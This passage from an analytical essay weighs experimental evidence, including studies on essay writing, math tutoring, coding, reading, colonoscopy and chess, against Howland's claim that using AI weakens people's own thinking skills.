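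This argument is strongest for decisions about one's own life. It is much weaker when someone else suffers from the mistakes, since a doctor who ignores a more accurate diagnosis to exercise her own judgment harms her patient. Voting falls in between, because the result affects everyone, and one could argue that a voter who takes good advice from a machine helps the neighbours. Howland's best answer comes from Aristotle, who saw politics as citizens working out together what is just. Citizens who all got their verdicts from a machine would no longer be deliberating, even if they still held elections.

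## Do studies show that using AI weakens these abilities?

Howland's account of disuse leads to four testable predictions. People who have used AI should do worse without it than people who never had it, and they should still do worse weeks or months later. The harm should spread beyond the task they handed over, because Howland says that AI weakens thinking in general. It should also depend on how people use AI, since someone who only asks a chatbot for criticism still does most of the work. Several of the studies here come close to testing what he says about skills, though no researcher has designed a study to test his argument, and none of these studies measures anything about liberty.

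### Essays and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people from universities around Boston write three short essays while wearing headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Each essay was written in a separate session, with a limit of 20 minutes. One third of the participants could use only ChatGPT, another third could search the web without AI, and the rest had no help. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in one part of the brain tracks activity in another, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without help.

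The lower brain activity is less alarming than it sounds. It is to be expected, because people who let a chatbot write much of their essay are doing less work at that moment. The recordings do not measure what those people can do later.

The researchers also asked everyone to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. After the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted one correctly, while 16 of the 18 people who wrote without help did. In the second session, when they knew the question was coming, 14 of the ChatGPT users managed it. So some of the original gap probably came from not paying attention to the text, which people can fix when they have a reason to.

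A fourth session came closer to testing Howland's claim. Eighteen people returned, and the nine who had been using ChatGPT now had to write alone. Their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's had been in its first session but lower than in its third, which is roughly what one would expect of people who had missed some practice. According to the paper's results section, seven of these nine quoted their essays correctly, but only one of the nine who had just switched to ChatGPT did. If so, poor quoting was associated with using the chatbot that day and mostly disappeared when people wrote alone.

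The paper's discussion section reverses the quoting result given in its results section, as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) pointed out in a comment. They also calculated that the design needed about 159 participants, and warned that weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. With only nine people in each group and a contradiction in the reporting, the study gives little support to the prediction that people do worse without AI after using it. If the results section is correct, the quoting figures are slight evidence against a lasting loss. The study tested only essay writing, so it is unknown whether any harm extends to other tasks.

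### What happens when the chatbot goes away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for Howland's argument in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which reports a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 students. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third group practised without AI. Then everyone took a test on the same topic without help.

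KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

This strongly supports the prediction that people do worse without AI after using it, because the researchers assigned the tools at random and the sample was large. It also supports the prediction that the harm depends on how AI is used, since the same model did no detectable damage when it gave only hints. But the hints did not raise test scores either. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both AI groups were far ahead. The test covered what the students had just practised, so the experiment leaves open whether the harm lasts or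 extends beyond that material.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults at work. They studied 52 mostly junior software engineers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar set of programming tools. The engineers who had an AI assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. On a quiz immediately afterwards, they averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic, the AI company that published an account of the research, points out that people need this skill to check what an AI has written.

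Scores varied widely with how the engineers used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better engineers may have asked better questions. The main result supports the prediction that people who use AI perform worse without it, and the comparison of approaches is weaker support for the claim that how people use AI matters. Because the quiz came minutes after the task, it cannot show whether the engineers would have caught up within a month.

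In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested reading, the ability Howland cares about most, in one of three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. Participants in the reading experiment answered five questions from SAT practice material, either with GPT-5 in a sidebar or with a list of general test-taking tips. The researchers then removed the sidebar and asked three more questions. Among the 168 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI got 76% of these right, and the others got 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group.

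The other two experiments used fractions. In the better controlled one, people who had been given AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not, and the difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was too small to rule out chance. Most participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People who had AI but said they ignored it solved the most, 89%, which suggests that the keenest participants chose not to use it.

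It is remarkable that about ten minutes of help had any effect. That is too short for anyone to forget how to read, so Liu and colleagues probably measured a drop in willingness more than a loss of ability. Participants earned the same fee however well they did, and someone who has just lost an effortless way to get answers may not bother with the last three questions. This still fits Howland's fear that people will lose the habit of thinking for themselves, because giving up sooner is a change of habit. The experiments support the prediction that people who have used AI perform worse without it, and the evidence now includes reading. They had no later test, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

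### A skill that people already had

The Turkish students and the software engineers were learning something new, so their low scores do not show that they lost a skill. The best evidence about people who could already do the job comes from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had begun using AI that spots adenomas on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

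A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, and these were experienced doctors, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months. The patients before and after were different people, and other changes at the centres, such as in how busy they were, could have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Some evidence also suggests otherwise. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes research by Okumura and colleagues on the same kind of AI as "a reassuring signal".

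The Polish study ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its software recognized images but did not generate text. The study tentatively supports the prediction that people do worse without AI after using it, and it is the only one here to do so for a skill built up over years. The centres kept the AI, so it is unknown whether the doctors would have recovered without it. The study provides no evidence on whether the harm spreads to reading or writing.

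### Does the harm last, and does it spread?

Two studies looked for lasting effects. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui describes a trial in which business administration undergraduates studied topics in AI, some with ChatGPT and some without any AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group remembered less, answering 57.5% of questions correctly against the other group's 68.5%. The trial enrolled 120 students, but its reported statistics imply that only about 85 took the test. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of the group without AI, that could explain part of the gap.

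Barcaui's result supports the prediction that the harm lasts, at least for knowledge of a particular subject. Howland's argument also requires evidence that AI weakens students' abilities, because a student who has forgotten how machine learning works may be as capable as ever of learning it again.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes the other study, which was about chess skill. More than 200 chess club members trained with an AI tutor for three months. All of them received automatic tips at certain moments, but half could also ask for help whenever they wanted, including the best next move. Those who could ask for help improved by 30% and the others by 64%, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

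The students who could ask for help rarely did at first. By the end they were asking for the best move every three or four turns, even though students said in follow-up interviews that they understood too much help would hurt their learning. This is good evidence for Howland's assumption that most people take the easier way, and better evidence than his remark about lazy students. The students had joined a chess club and presumably wanted to improve, so the problem goes beyond compulsory homework.

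Every student in this experiment had some AI help, and both groups improved. The experiment shows that students given unlimited help can do worse than those given limited help for weeks afterwards, which supports the predictions that the harm lasts and that it depends on how AI is used. It cannot show that either group would have done better without AI.

Very little evidence supports Howland's broadest claim, that the harm will spread to other kinds of thinking. Most of these researchers tested people on the same kind of task they had just practised. One exception is an essay-writing experiment with 117 participants by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) includes in its review of the evidence. ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much people learned or how well they applied what they learned to new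 problems. But participants with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which would worry Howland. The experiment doesn't support his broadest claim, though it was small and could easily have missed a small effect.

### Experiments in which AI helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite of what Howland would expect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury, a selective college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use generative AI, and the rest could not. All the students then immediately took a test without help. Those from the rooms without AI got 56.3% right, and those from the rooms with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher.

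A week later everyone took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. The AI group was still 5.1 points ahead on the test, and graders who did not know which students had used AI rated that group's essays higher for style, clarity and relevance. So in this experiment, using AI improved how people later did without it, and most of the benefit lasted at least a week.

This may be because the AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Howland's argument assumes that people who give up mental work do not replace it with anything as useful, but these students replaced some of it with reading. Students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains on the test. Those who used it to write their essays produced better essays on the day, but the improvement was gone a week later.

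These were strong students who had volunteered for a study of learning. They worked in a supervised room and knew that their scores affected their chances of winning money. A student working alone on an essay that is due soon has different reasons for using a chatbot. The study's conditions may explain why its result differs so much from Barcaui's, where students did not know that a test was coming. Knowing about a test isn't enough on its own to prevent worse scores, though. Shen and Tamkin told their engineers about the quiz, and those with AI still did worse, although the engineers had also been told to work as fast as possible.

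Contractor and Reyes compared their findings with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments on AI and learning. The estimates averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up about seven places. They varied widely, with losses tending to come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from tools that coached the learner. One AI tutor that worked from the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

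An older experiment also found that AI could help people learn when it explained their work rather than doing it for them. For *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with no hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human tutors' hints.

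Kumar and colleagues took this furthest in a 2026 trial with 968 people, which Fan also reviews. The participants practised expressing empathy, and the AI only assessed their attempts and gave advice. They improved by almost one standard deviation, which is a large effect. A chatbot that criticizes a student's finished essay on Thrasymachus is similarly giving feedback on work the student did.

The prediction that people do worse without AI after using it is false as a general rule. The evidence supports much better the prediction that the effect depends on how people use AI, although some of that evidence is weaker. The Middlebury students chose how to use AI, whereas in Turkey the researchers decided who got answers and who got hints, so the Middlebury students who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

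### Teachers' opinions and falling reading scores

Many teachers share Howland's worry. Education Next's *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* (2026) cites a national survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities in which 95% of faculty believed that AI would increase students' overreliance on such tools, and 90% believed that it would weaken their critical thinking. Teachers know their students well, so their broad agreement is a good reason to investigate. But the survey measured only what faculty expected and didn't test any students. Opinion is also divided, since the Middlebury students expected AI to improve their test scores.

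Dan Sarofian-Butin, the professor whose students had relied on ChatGPT instead of thinking for themselves, wrote the Education Next essay. He now has his students use AI as a tutor and discussion partner, and he argues that American students were struggling with reading, writing and critical thinking long before chatbots arrived.

Official reading scores support him. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's regular test of schoolchildren, scores reading from 0 to 500. The average for eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, was 268 in 2013, 263 in 2019, 260 in early 2022 and 258 in early 2024. Eight points of that ten-point fall came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. School closures during the pandemic may explain part of the fall between 2019 and 2022, but not the five-point fall before that.

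The decline in reading that Howland blamed on ChatGPT in 2023 was real, but it had begun about a decade earlier. The last two points could be an effect of AI or a continuation of that trend, and national averages cannot show which. They also cannot test any of the four predictions, because they do not record which children used a chatbot or what for.

Fan describes slightly more direct evidence from a 2026 study by Rismanchian and colleagues, which covered 3.2 million interactions on a learning website that adjusts its lessons to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve for them. Their later results got worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. This is what we would expect if students were using AI to get through the work and learning less from it, so it gives some support to the prediction that people do worse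 without AI. But other things also changed in those years, and the website had no record of what students typed into ChatGPT.

Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population. Companies that run general chatbots have records of millions of conversations but do not test what their users can do without AI. The experiments that do test this have had at most about a thousand participants.
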